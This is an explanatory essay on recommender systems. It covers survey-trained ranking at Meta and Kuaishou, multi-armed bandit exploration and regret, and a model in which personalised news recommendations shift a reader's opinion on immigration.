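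The study has limits. Twenty tweets is a small pool, and the algorithm had chosen about half of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They might also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry posts, in which case their clicks would be better evidence of what they prefer than their answers. The comparison doesn't establish whether impulse, curiosity or something else caused the gap.

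More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. It found a related mismatch, which it attributes to tensions within engagement itself.

### Training on survey answers

Behaviour alone cannot separate these cases, so several platforms now ask some users about individual items and train on the answers. *USM* (2024) uses in-feed surveys to limit bad experiences, on the grounds that negative signals are scarce and recommenders tend to give more weight to positive ones.

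In 2026, Meta described a larger system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Every day, the system picks some viewing sessions at random and shows one question about a video the person has just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers into two categories, match or no match, to reduce noise.

Thousands of answers a day are far too few to train a large recommender from scratch, so Meta trains a small model on top of its main one. The small model's inputs are the main model's predictions of user actions, such as likes, and some extra features of the user and the video. It learns which combinations of these go with a good survey answer, and can then estimate the probability of a match for videos that nobody has been surveyed about. In effect, the survey answers help set the weights on the predicted actions.

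Meta compared this model with its previous rule for guessing people's interests. *Precision* is the share of videos flagged as a match that users also rated as a match. *Recall* is the share of all matching videos that the method flagged.

| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3% is the precision of one rule for guessing interests, not the share of clicks or likes that reflect real interest. Together, the three measures imply that users rated about 39% of the videos as a match, so flagging videos at random would have had a precision of about 39%. The earlier rule was not much better. Out of 1,000 videos, it would flag about 370, of which 178 would be matches, while the survey model would flag about 410, of which 260 would be matches.

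The model's estimate is now one input to the final ranking. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the estimates earlier in the process to find more videos that fit a person's interests. In an A/B test that randomly split over 10 million users into groups, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. The model of Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar suggests that recommenders should move in this direction.

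The improvement in survey ratings is unsurprising, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same question. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that the old ranking was missing videos that people both wanted and would engage with, and that at least some of the gap between engagement and preference was not a real conflict.

### Two other surveys

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asks users a more direct question: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe how the company trains its recommender on the answers ("satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain"). They worry mainly that the huge volume of clicks and watch time would outweigh the few answers. They therefore train a separate set of parameters on the answers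 to score satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones, and the behavioural data cannot overwrite these parameters. Another term in the training objective moves the main ranking towards the order that the answers suggest.

Li and colleagues tested this for seven days in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

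In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues instead asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with the one about matching interests and with a third, about whether the video was worth the user's time. Each question went to a separate sample and got about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries.

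They then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time using only behaviour and background data, and 83% of the time when they added the answer about returning. Neither of the other answers made a significant difference, although one of them was to the question about interests that Meta used for Reels. An answer can evidently help rank videos without helping much to predict whether someone will return the next day.

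In a 14-day live test, Bakhshi and colleagues moved videos up when their model was confident of a positive answer, moved them down when it expected a negative one, and left the rest in place. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Two weeks is too short to show whether people were better off in the longer run.

### Who answers, and how often

Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so it collects fewer than 1 answer for every 10,000 views. Asking more often would produce more answers but also interrupt more people.

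People who answer a satisfaction survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional users whether they were satisfied with a video. Forty frequent users answer and 80% of them say yes, while only 10 occasional users answer and 40% of them say yes. Overall, 36 of the 50 answers are positive, or 72%. The usual correction gives more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. Here, each occasional user's answer should count four times as much as a frequent user's, which lowers the satisfaction rate to 60%.

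Meta weights its answers to correct for this, and Bakhshi and colleagues weight theirs by age, region, activity and time on the platform. The correction works only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. If dissatisfied occasional users are the least likely to respond, even 60% is too high, and no one could tell from the data.

The timing of the question also affects who answers it. Kuaishou asks only after a person has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that they have something to judge. It therefore gets no answers from people who swiped away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues asked at random, including about videos that users had skipped.

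### Answers and return visits as proxies

A survey answer is also a proxy, and what it measures depends on the question. A person may be satisfied with a video about a celebrity's divorce, say that it matches their interests, and still not want to spend their evenings watching such videos. Brown's paper on authenticity is about this last kind of desire, a desire about which desires to act on. None of the questions above covers it, because they are all about a single video and are answered moments after the person has watched it, when the answers may still come from System 1. In the chips example, a guest who is asked after each chip whether it was good could say yes every time.

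Li and colleagues compare survey answers with behaviour and find that people who said they were satisfied also engaged more with the video than they usually do. This suggests that people took the question seriously. But it cannot show that the answers are right when they differ from what behaviour indicates, and a survey is worth running because of those cases.

Return visits avoid some of these problems, because people have time to reflect before they come back. But Zou and colleagues note that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative. Return visits also don't measure how much people benefit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user opens the app whenever they expect a visit to be worth more than doing something else, so they come back as reliably for a net benefit of 0.1 as for one of 10.

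## Collecting clicks versus finding the best item when tastes are fixed

Suppose now that the reader looks at every headline, every headline is accurate, and each click means that the reader wanted that article. The reader also knows their own tastes, and no article changes them. The aggregator still can't fully pursue both collecting clicks and finding the best article, because it learns only about the articles it shows.

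Mathematicians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) explains that the name comes from "one-armed bandit," American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, called *arms*, with unknown payouts and has to decide where to put each coin. For the aggregator, the arms are the two positions on immigration, and a click is a payout of 1. Fixed tastes mean that each arm's click probability never changes.

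### Two kinds of regret

An item's *gap* is the difference between its click probability and that of the best item. The best item has a gap of zero. After a trial of some number of showings, the two kinds of regret are

cumulative regret R = Σ (gap of item × expected number of times shown)

simple regret r = Σ (gap of item × probability of naming it as best).

R is a total over the whole trial, while r is a loss per later showing.

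*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are patients who need a cure, so every use of a poor treatment matters and cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing skin cream formulas loses little when a volunteer gets a poor one. It cares about the formula it will eventually sell, so it should measure simple regret.

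### Fifty articles for one reader

Suppose our reader clicks on 65% of articles in favour of immigration and 35% of articles against. The aggregator doesn't know this. It will show 50 articles and then name the position with the higher click-through rate, choosing at random if they tie.

If the aggregator shows 25 articles on each side, it can expect 25 clicks. Suppose instead that an editor guesses correctly that the reader leans in favour, and the aggregator shows 47 articles in favour and 3 against. The expected number of clicks is then 47 × 0.65 + 3 × 0.35 = 31.6.

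| | 25 and 25 | 47 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks | 25 | 31.6 |
| Cumulative regret | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of naming the wrong position | 1.5% | 18.8% |
| Simple regret | 0.005 | 0.056 |

These error rates are exact. With the even split, there is a 1.0% chance that the CTRs come out in the wrong order and a 1.1% chance of a tie, half of which counts as an error. With the split of 47 and 3, ties almost never happen. The normal approximation gives 1.3% for the even split and about 15% for the uneven one, which is too low because three articles are too few for the approximation to work well.

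Most of the errors come from those three articles. The reader has a 24% chance of clicking on exactly two of them, which means a CTR of 67% for the articles against. The CTR for the articles in favour is then lower than 67% about three times in five. The reader also has a 4% chance of clicking on all three.

The even split collects 6.6 fewer clicks during the trial but gains about 0.052 clicks on each later showing, so it makes up the loss after about 127 more articles. An operator who expects the reader to leave sooner should prefer the uneven split, provided there is some reason to trust the editor. If the editor's guess is wrong, the uneven split would bring only 18.4 clicks, with the same 18.8% chance of an error.

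A real system would usually adjust the split in response to early clicks instead of fixing it in advance. The split itself would then contain some evidence about the reader, and the error rates would differ from those in the table. But the system would still learn little about a position it seldom showed.

### Choosing the error rate in advance

An operator can also choose an acceptable risk of error, δ, and let the length of the trial vary. *Open Problem* (2023) describes this version, in which the operator can stop at any time and must then name the best item. The chance of naming the wrong one must be at most δ for any set of true click probabilities in which a single item is best.

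Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, derived a lower bound on the average number of showings that any such method needs. Their method, Track-and-Stop, matches the bound as δ becomes very small. For our reader, the bound is about 100 showings for δ = 1% and about 150 for δ = 0.1%.

An even split of 50 showings had an error rate of only 1.5% because this reader has a strong preference, which the operator could not have known in advance. If the reader clicked on 52% of articles on one side and 48% on the other, the same split would give the wrong answer about 39% of the time. A method that guarantees a 1% error rate must also work for readers with such weak preferences, which is why it takes 100 showings even for this reader. When the click rates are 52% and 48%, it needs at least 5,600 showings on average.

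With many items, insisting on the best one can waste many showings. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, note that the chance of missing the best item depends on its lead over the runner-up, which may be tiny. Simple regret avoids this problem because choosing a close runner-up adds almost no regret. They analyse Sequential Halving, which divides the showings equally between several stages and drops the worse half of the items after each stage. With 8 articles and 2,400 showings, it would show each article 100 times, then each of the best four 200 times, then each of the best two 400 times. They prove that the method's simple regret is close to the best possible in the worst case.

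### Greedy, ε-greedy and upper-confidence rules

The simplest way to collect clicks is the greedy rule, which shows every item once and then always shows the one with the highest CTR so far. As described earlier, one unlucky showing can make the system abandon a position for good. For our reader, this happens if they skip the article in favour and click the one against, which has a 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12% chance. The aggregator then loses an average of 0.3 clicks per showing for as long as it runs.

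An *ε-greedy* rule avoids this trap by occasionally showing something else. With two positions, we can define the exploration rate ε as the probability of showing the one with the lower click record. (In the textbook version, ε is the probability of picking at random from all the items.) If ε is 6%, the aggregator shows on average 3 articles out of 50 from the position with the lower record. It will eventually rank the positions correctly, but because it never stops exploring, it still loses an average of 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 clicks per showing, even after a million showings.

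*Upper-confidence rules* explore less as they learn more. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The system considers all the click probabilities that are plausible given the data, and treats each item as if the most favourable of them were true. One common version shows the item with the highest value of

clicks ÷ showings + √(2 ln t ÷ showings),

where t is the number of the current showing. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the aggregator has shown 40 articles in favour, with 26 clicks, and 10 against, with 3 clicks. For the 51st showing, articles in favour score 0.65 + 0.44 = 1.09 and articles against score 0.30 + 0.89 = 1.19. The aggregator therefore shows an article against, although its CTR is less than half as high. If the reader ignores that article and the next one against, the bonus shrinks enough for articles in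 favour to take the lead.

For two items, this rule's cumulative regret is at most (8 ÷ gap) × ln n + 2, where n is the number of showings. For our reader, that means at most 370 lost clicks over a million showings, while the ε-greedy rule with ε = 6% would lose about 18,000. Over 10,000 showings, the limit is 248, while ε-greedy would lose only about 180 once it had the right order. Over 50 showings, the limit of 106 is useless, because showing only articles against would lose just 15.

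Another popular method is *Thompson sampling*, which Thompson introduced in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. For each item, the system draws a random click probability from the range that the item's data make plausible, then shows the item with the highest draw. An item with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is shown again.

### The Yahoo experiment

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied upper-confidence rules to the Today Module, a panel on Yahoo's front page that highlighted one of four articles. Editors supplied a pool of candidates that changed every hour. A rule that treated each article as a separate arm would have to start learning again whenever a new article arrived, and would ignore differences between readers.

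The LinUCB method predicts clicks from features of the visitor and the article. It adds a bonus to each prediction that is larger for combinations unlike those already in the data. A young sports fan's response to one football story therefore also reduces uncertainty about similar readers and stories.

The researchers tested LinUCB on logs instead of live visitors. Yahoo had shown some visitors articles chosen at random and recorded the clicks. For each of these visits, they let the algorithm choose an article. If it chose the one the visitor had seen, they counted the response and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, they skipped the visit. Because Yahoo had chosen at random, the remaining visits were a fair sample of how people would have responded to the algorithm. A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*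 (2010), compares this replay method with live results.

The data covered more than 33 million events. LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit method that didn't use features. The experiment measured only clicks collected, so it doesn't show whether LinUCB was better at identifying each reader's favourite kind of article.

### A floor on simple regret

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a method which guarantees low cumulative regret cannot also make simple regret fall as fast as possible. Suppose a method guarantees that, for any set of click probabilities, its cumulative regret grows no faster than some function R(n), apart from a constant factor. Then for at least one way of ordering the items,

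r ≥ (Δ ÷ 2) × e^(−C × R(n)),

where Δ is the best item's lead over the runner-up and C is a constant that depends on the click probabilities. In short, simple regret can't fall faster than e^(−C·R). The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher this floor.

The theorem applies to any set of at least three items whose click probabilities are all different and all below 1. It holds however the operator chooses the item to name. The ordering condition is needed because a method that always shows item 3, for instance, has no regret when item 3 is the best.

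The proof uses a trial in which, by bad luck, neither the best item nor the worst gets a click. A method with low cumulative regret will stop showing both fairly soon and show items that do get clicks. The operator then has the same evidence about the best item as about the worst, a handful of showings and no clicks. Any rule for choosing between them will be wrong for at least one of the two possible orders. Such bad luck is much more likely when the method shows these items only a few times. An item with a 65% click probability has a 4% chance of getting no clicks in 3 showings, but a chance of about 4 in a trillion in 25.

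This argument needs a third item to take over the showings, so the theorem doesn't cover our reader's two positions.

For upper-confidence rules, R(n) grows like ln n, so the floor on simple regret is a negative power of n, and doubling the length of the trial divides it by a fixed factor. With an even split, simple regret can fall exponentially, and doubling the trial roughly squares a small chance of error. The even split therefore identifies the best item more reliably in a long enough trial. A larger uncertainty bonus moves an upper-confidence rule in the same direction. It raises the bound on cumulative regret and lowers the bound on simple regret.

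### Why click-collecting can win in a short trial

The theorem applies to long trials, which may have to be very long. In simulations with 20 items, Bubeck and colleagues found that, after an unclear start, upper-confidence rules had lower simple regret than an even split. They did not run the simulations long enough for the even split to do better. By that point, simple regret is usually too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

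An even split gives most of its showings to items that are clearly not the best. With 20 articles and 400 showings, each article gets 20, including those almost nobody clicks. An upper-confidence rule soon moves most showings to the few articles with good records, which the operator needs to tell apart. Sequential Halving is designed to concentrate showings in this way.

Collecting clicks therefore helps the system find the best item at first, but starts to hurt once the system settles on a favourite and shows the remaining contenders too rarely to find out whether one of them is better.

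### What exploration costs users

*Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) tested how people react when a recommender explores by showing them items it is unsure about. The behavioural study, with more than 600 people, varied the amount of exploration in the recommendations. People's reactions were not proportional to that amount. Some exploration had little effect on their short-term satisfaction or behaviour, which suggests that a system can collect some of its data with almost no loss of engagement.

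In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) measured the drawbacks and benefits of exploration separately on Facebook Watch, a video service. For four weeks, some users got about 6% of their videos from creators new to them. The researchers also trained two versions of the recommender on the same total amount of data, one with data from these videos and one without. Combining the two conditions gave four groups of users. The table compares three of them with the group that got neither change.

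| | Engagement | Strong creator connections |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Model trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

A user has a "strong creator connection" after engaging with the same creator's videos at least a set number of times within a set period. Exploratory videos alone reduced engagement by half a percent, while people whose recommender had learned from other users' exploration gained about half that much. Users who had both changes showed no detectable loss of engagement and formed noticeably more of these connections. Mahajan and colleagues found that strong creator connections were strongly correlated with later engagement, but four weeks is too short to confirm that the extra connections would also lead to more engagement later.

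### Measuring the return

Ordinary A/B tests tend to underestimate the benefits of exploration. Chen and colleagues at Google (2023) report that these tests often show a neutral or even negative effect on engagement. One problem is that both groups of users are shown videos from the same collection. If exploration in one group reveals that a new video is good, the recommender starts showing it to the other group too, so both groups benefit from exploration but only one has its drawbacks.

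The Google researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could discover only its own share of the videos. On a large short-video platform, exploration led roughly 50% more videos to reach high interaction counts over three months. In a separate test, making fewer videos available lowered the number of satisfied daily users. Together, these results suggest that exploration helps users in the long run by giving them more good videos to choose from.

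*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer measurement from Pinterest, a service where people save and share images. In a long-running experiment, one group of users saw only content created before the experiment started. Everyone else could also see new content, but Pinterest removed an equal amount at random from their pool to keep the two pools the same size. The long-term benefits of exploration for retention were larger than its short-term losses.

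The gain from new content in what Pinterest calls successful sessions was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. In 2025, new content raised shopping sessions by 18.5%. Pinterest puts this at 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America and 8.3 times the gain elsewhere, which implies that other sessions rose by roughly 3.5% and 2.2%. These figures measure the whole effect of having new content, and exploration is only part of that effect.

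Pinterest's exploration bonus for an item is

α ÷ √(1 + β × times shown),

where α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how quickly it shrinks. If β is 0.01, an item has half of its original bonus after 300 showings and a tenth after 9,900. The company does not try to explore everything, since it has hundreds of billions of items. It picks promising new ones, and drops an item from exploration once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is too low.

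Gudmundsson and colleagues also found that some of the apparent need for exploration came from a bias in Pinterest's recommender. Its models relied heavily on an item's past engagement, so their predictions for new items were too low. During training, the engineers randomly hid some of this history, which made the models rely more on the content itself. This improved predictions for new items, so Pinterest needed less deliberate exploration.

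### An accidental exploration

A campaign to make people sleep more shows how much a recommender can miss without exploration. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a large short-video platform that had recorded videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. The platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for randomly chosen users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

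Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they liked it. The campaign produced that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more related videos. The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase. Forced exploration is less certain as the explanation, though it fits the changes the researchers found in what people saw.

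The recommender learned more about what these users would watch, but many of them might still have preferred to sleep. Exploration improves a system's estimates of whatever it measures, so it can't correct a poor proxy for what users prefer.

### When the conflict is small

With few items, heavy traffic and clear differences in CTR, a system can collect nearly all the available clicks and still identify the best item. Suppose a site has a million showings a day and two articles with true CTRs of 5% and 4%. If it gives the weaker article 1% of the showings, it loses about 100 clicks a day out of 50,000. Those 10,000 showings are enough to measure the weaker article's CTR to within about 0.2 percentage points, much less than the one-point gap between the articles.

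A live test at the gaming platform Roblox came close to this situation. Developers can add a new thumbnail for a game while the system is still comparing the existing ones. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) report that the old system discarded all its data whenever a thumbnail was added and treated every thumbnail as if it had a 50% chance of success. Their version kept the data and set the new thumbnail's initial chance of beating the current leader at either 3% or 10%.

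Over 20 days, the share of showings that went to losing thumbnails fell from 64.1% under the old system to 52.1% with the 3% setting and 50.6% with the 10% setting. The share of showings that led to a play session of reasonable length rose by about 0.2% with either setting. New thumbnails won 71.65% of the time with the 3% setting and 71.73% with the 10% setting, so extra exploration at the start made almost no difference to which thumbnail won. Roblox chose 10% partly because developers could barely see a 3% share on their traffic charts and felt the system was neglecting their new images.

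The conflict is also smaller when two items are nearly equal, but for a different reason. Identifying the better one takes a great many showings, but picking the wrong one makes very little difference.

The conflict is much larger for a single reader. A site may have millions of visitors, but it shows each of them only a few dozen articles on a given issue. If an aggregator explores 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that in 50 articles it will never show the reader the position with the lower click record. It could also use data from similar readers, as LinUCB does, but that works badly for a reader with unusual tastes.

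## A model in which recommendations change the reader's opinion

The assumption that readers' tastes are fixed is a poor one if articles persuade people. A reader who has seen thirty headlines in favour of immigration may be more likely to click on the next one than they were to click on the first. If so, the click rates that the aggregator is trying to measure depend partly on which headlines it has already shown.

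Rossi and colleagues' model of this loop is small enough to simulate in a few lines of code. They posted the paper in 2018, revised it in 2019, and published the journal version, *The Closed Loop Between Opinion Formation and Personalized Recommendations*, in 2022.

### The rules

The reader's opinion, o, is a number between −1 (entirely against immigration) and +1 (entirely in favour). An article's position, p, is either +1 or −1. The reader starts with a prejudice, o₀, and each article then changes the opinion:

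o(t+1) = α·o₀ + β·o(t) + γ·p(t),

where t counts the articles. The prior weight α, the memory weight β and the influence weight γ cannot be negative and sum to one.

In their first examples, Rossi and colleagues use α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.70 and o₀ = 0.30. An article in favour then moves the opinion from 0.30 to

0.15 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405,

while an article against moves it to 0.105.

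The equation is close to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of social influence in which people average the views of those around them but stay attached to their initial views. According to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, the Friedkin–Johnsen model has extensive empirical support. But that model describes people influencing one another, while in this equation articles take the place of the other people.

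The reader clicks on an article with

probability of a click = ½ + ½·o·p.

At an opinion of 0.30, this gives rates of 65% for articles in favour and 35% for articles against, the same as in the earlier fifty-article trial. The rule comes from *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012), which defines a biased user as one who accepts an item with a probability equal to their leaning towards that kind of item.

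The recommender follows the two-position ε-greedy rule described earlier, showing the position with the lower click-through rate with probability ε. Rossi and colleagues call the rule "2ε-greedy" because it is equivalent to choosing a position at random with probability 2ε and otherwise showing the one with the higher rate. They accept that it is not the best possible rule, but cite research supporting it where conditions change over time. The click-through rates include every click since the first article, and old clicks count as much as new ones.

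To simulate the model:

1. Set the opinion to o₀. Set four counters to zero, for the articles shown and the clicks received on each side.
2. Show one article from each side, in random order.
3. For every article, including those two, first draw a click using the current opinion, then update the counters and the opinion.
4. From the third article on, choose the position with the ε rule. If the two click-through rates are equal, toss a coin.
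5. Repeat for 1,000 articles or more.

### Influence without a click

The opinion equation has no term for clicks. A reader's opinion changes as much when they scroll past an article as when they open it, because the model assumes that the headline alone is enough to influence them.

Rossi and colleagues defend this partly by citing Chaiken's heuristic model of persuasion, in which people often change their opinions after superficial judgments based on very little information. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) offers some newer support. In four online experiments, people browsed newspaper pages that contained the names of fictitious politicians, then voted in a mock election. They preferred the names that had appeared more often, except when the news was decidedly negative. So exposure alone can sway people, although preferring a familiar name is different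 from adopting a position on immigration.

Their other reason, which they find more compelling, is that the assumption isolates the effect of the recommender. The reader has a confirmation bias when clicking but takes in every headline even-handedly. If the aggregator picked positions at random, the bias would not affect the reader's opinion. It matters only because the recommender responds to clicks, so if what the reader absorbs is one-sided, the recommendations made it so.

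### How one position takes over

In simulations, the recommender usually ends up showing one position most of the time. Rossi and colleagues distinguish +1-majority runs, with mostly articles in favour, from −1-majority runs, with mostly articles against. Either kind of run can occur with the same reader.

The table shows one possible start for the reader with a prejudice of 0.30. The reader skips the first article, which is in favour, and clicks on the second, which is against.

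| Article | Position | Opinion before | Chance of a click | Response | Clicks in favour | Clicks against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In favour | 0.30 | 65% | Skipped | 0 of 1 | – |
| 2 | Against | 0.41 | 30% | Clicked | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | Against | 0.18 | 41% | Skipped | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | Against | 0.02 | 49% | Clicked | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Against | −0.09 | 55% | Clicked | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

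After two articles, the position against has the better click record, so the system shows articles against 95% of the time. Each one makes the reader less favourable. By the fifth article, a reader who started out mildly in favour is more likely than not to click on an article against. The early record was misleading when the system acted on it, but the reader's later clicks match it because the articles have changed the reader's opinion.

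Such starts are fairly common. Averaged over the two possible orders, the position against leads after two articles 13% of the time, the position in favour leads 41% of the time, and otherwise they are tied.

In one of the runs that Rossi and colleagues plot, the majority of articles is against at first but in favour by the end. Such a reversal becomes much less likely as the reader sees more articles. In a long run with a −1 majority, the reader clicks on about 65% of the articles against and 35% of those in favour. After 100 articles, they have seen about 5 in favour and would need to have clicked on 4 of them for articles in favour to have the higher click-through rate, which has a chance of about 5%. After 1,000 articles, they have seen about 50 in favour and would need to have clicked on around 33, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000.

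Because runs divide in this way, the average opinion over all of them can be one that hardly any reader holds. With the same weights and no prejudice either way, a reader is equally likely to end up near 0.45 or near −0.45, so the average is zero. Rossi and colleagues therefore analyse the two kinds of run separately.

### The long-run opinion and click-through rate

In a +1-majority run, the average position of the articles is

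(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−1) = 1 − 2ε.

Once the average opinion has stopped changing, it must be the same before and after an article. Putting the average position into the opinion equation gives

o = α·o₀ + β·o + γ(1 − 2ε).

Since 1 − β = α + γ, the solution is

o = (α·o₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)) ÷ (α + γ).

In a −1-majority run, the average position is −(1 − 2ε), and the plus sign in the numerator becomes a minus.

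The memory weight β does not affect the long-run value, only how quickly the reader's opinion approaches it. Each article multiplies the average distance from that value by β. With β = 0.70, about a sixth of the distance remains after five articles and 3% after ten.

The overall CTR in a +1-majority run is the average of the click probabilities for the two positions, weighted by how often the system shows each:

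CTR = (1 − ε)(½ + ½·o) + ε(½ − ½·o) = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)·o.

In a −1-majority run, the CTR is ½ − ½(1 − 2ε)·o, where o is normally negative. If the system chooses at random, ε = ½ and the CTR is 50% whatever the reader's opinion is.

For the example, with ε = 0.05, the formulas give the following.

| What the reader sees | Long-run opinion | CTR, articles in favour | CTR, articles against | Overall CTR |
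|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in favour | 0.60 | 80% | 20% | 77% |
| 95% against | −0.30 | 35% | 65% | 63.5% |
| Half and half | 0.15 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50% |

In a single run, the opinion fluctuates around these averages. In the +1-majority run that Rossi and colleagues plot, it is often around 0.65, the level an unbroken series of articles in favour would bring it to. One article against lowers it to 0.35, and it takes about five articles in favour to bring it back to 0.60.

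The second row of the table shows how badly a click record can mislead. Before the first article, this reader would have clicked on 65% of articles in favour and 35% of those against. In the record of a −1-majority run, the figures are 35% in favour and 65% against. An operator who had only this record would conclude that the reader is against immigration, which is correct as a description of the reader's present opinion. But if the best recommendation is the position that suits the reader's prejudice, the system is showing the wrong position 95% of the time.

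The aggregator also loses clicks, since a run with mostly +1 articles would bring in 13.5 more per 100 articles. Exploring 5% of the time will not reveal this, because the many articles against have already lowered the reader's opinion, and the reader clicks on a test article in favour only 35% of the time. To reach the 80% in the first row, the system would have to keep showing articles in favour until the reader's opinion changed, and at first it would get fewer clicks than before. If the reader's tastes were fixed, a few dozen test showings would be enough to find the better position.

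The derivation treats each article in a run as an independent draw and assumes that the same position leads throughout. However, in runs where one position keeps its lead, the draws tend to favor that position slightly more than average, and the formulas ignore this. Rossi and colleagues list a more rigorous justification as an open problem, although their simulations closely match the formulas.

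### Opinion distortion and the gain in clicks

Rossi and colleagues measure the recommender's effect on the reader by comparing it with random recommendations. *Opinion distortion*, written Δ, is the long-run opinion with the recommender minus the long-run opinion when each article is equally likely to take either side. With random recommendations, the articles average out to zero, so the opinion tends to α·o₀ ÷ (α + γ). Subtracting this from the long-run opinion leaves

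Δ = ±γ(1 − 2ε) ÷ (α + γ),

with a plus for +1-majority runs and a minus for −1-majority runs. In the example, Δ is 0.45 or −0.45. Its size does not depend on the prejudice.

The choice of baseline matters because a random mixture also changes the reader's opinion, from 0.30 to 0.15 in the example. Compared with the prejudice, a +1-majority run raises the opinion by 0.30 and a −1-majority run lowers it by 0.60.

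The *CTR gain*, written Γ, is the long-run CTR minus the 50% that random recommendations achieve:

Γ = ±½(1 − 2ε) × α·o₀ ÷ (α + γ) + ½(1 − 2ε)² × γ ÷ (α + γ).

The first term is the gain from favouring one position if the reader's opinion stayed where random recommendations would leave it. The second is the extra gain from moving that opinion. In a +1-majority run of the example, the terms contribute 6.75 and 20.25 percentage points, so three-quarters of the 27-point gain comes from changing the reader's opinion. That share would be half if the change were measured from the prejudice of 0.30. In a −1-majority run, the first term is a loss of 6.75 points, because the system favours the side that suits the reader less, and the total gain is 13.5 points.

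For a reader with no prejudice, the first term is zero and the gain is 20.25 points in either kind of run. The aggregator reaches a CTR of about 70% although the reader had no preference for it to discover.

The two measures are directly related. In a +1-majority run, the gain is ½(1 − 2ε) times the long-run opinion, which is α·o₀ ÷ (α + γ) + Δ. The definition of Δ also gives 1 − 2ε = Δ(α + γ) ÷ γ. Substituting this removes ε:

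Γ = ½(α ÷ γ)·o₀·Δ + ½((α + γ) ÷ γ)·Δ².

The same equation holds for −1-majority runs, where Δ is negative. For our reader, it becomes Γ = 0.15Δ + Δ². The exploration rate ε determines how far along this curve the aggregator goes, but the curve depends only on the reader. As long as the same position leads, no choice of ε brings the extra clicks without the accompanying distortion.

| Exploration rate ε | Size of distortion | Opinion, +1 majority | CTR, +1 majority | Opinion, −1 majority | CTR, −1 majority |
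|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 81.4% | −0.34 | 66.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 77.0% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 72.0% | −0.25 | 60.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 60.0% | −0.10 | 52.5% |

Because of the squared term, reducing the distortion sharply reduces the gain. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.275 would halve the distortion in a +1-majority run but cut the gain by more than two-thirds, from 27 points to 8.4. With fixed tastes, exploring loses clicks only because the system sometimes shows the less attractive item. In this model, exploring also makes the favoured item less attractive, because each exploratory article draws the reader back towards the other side.

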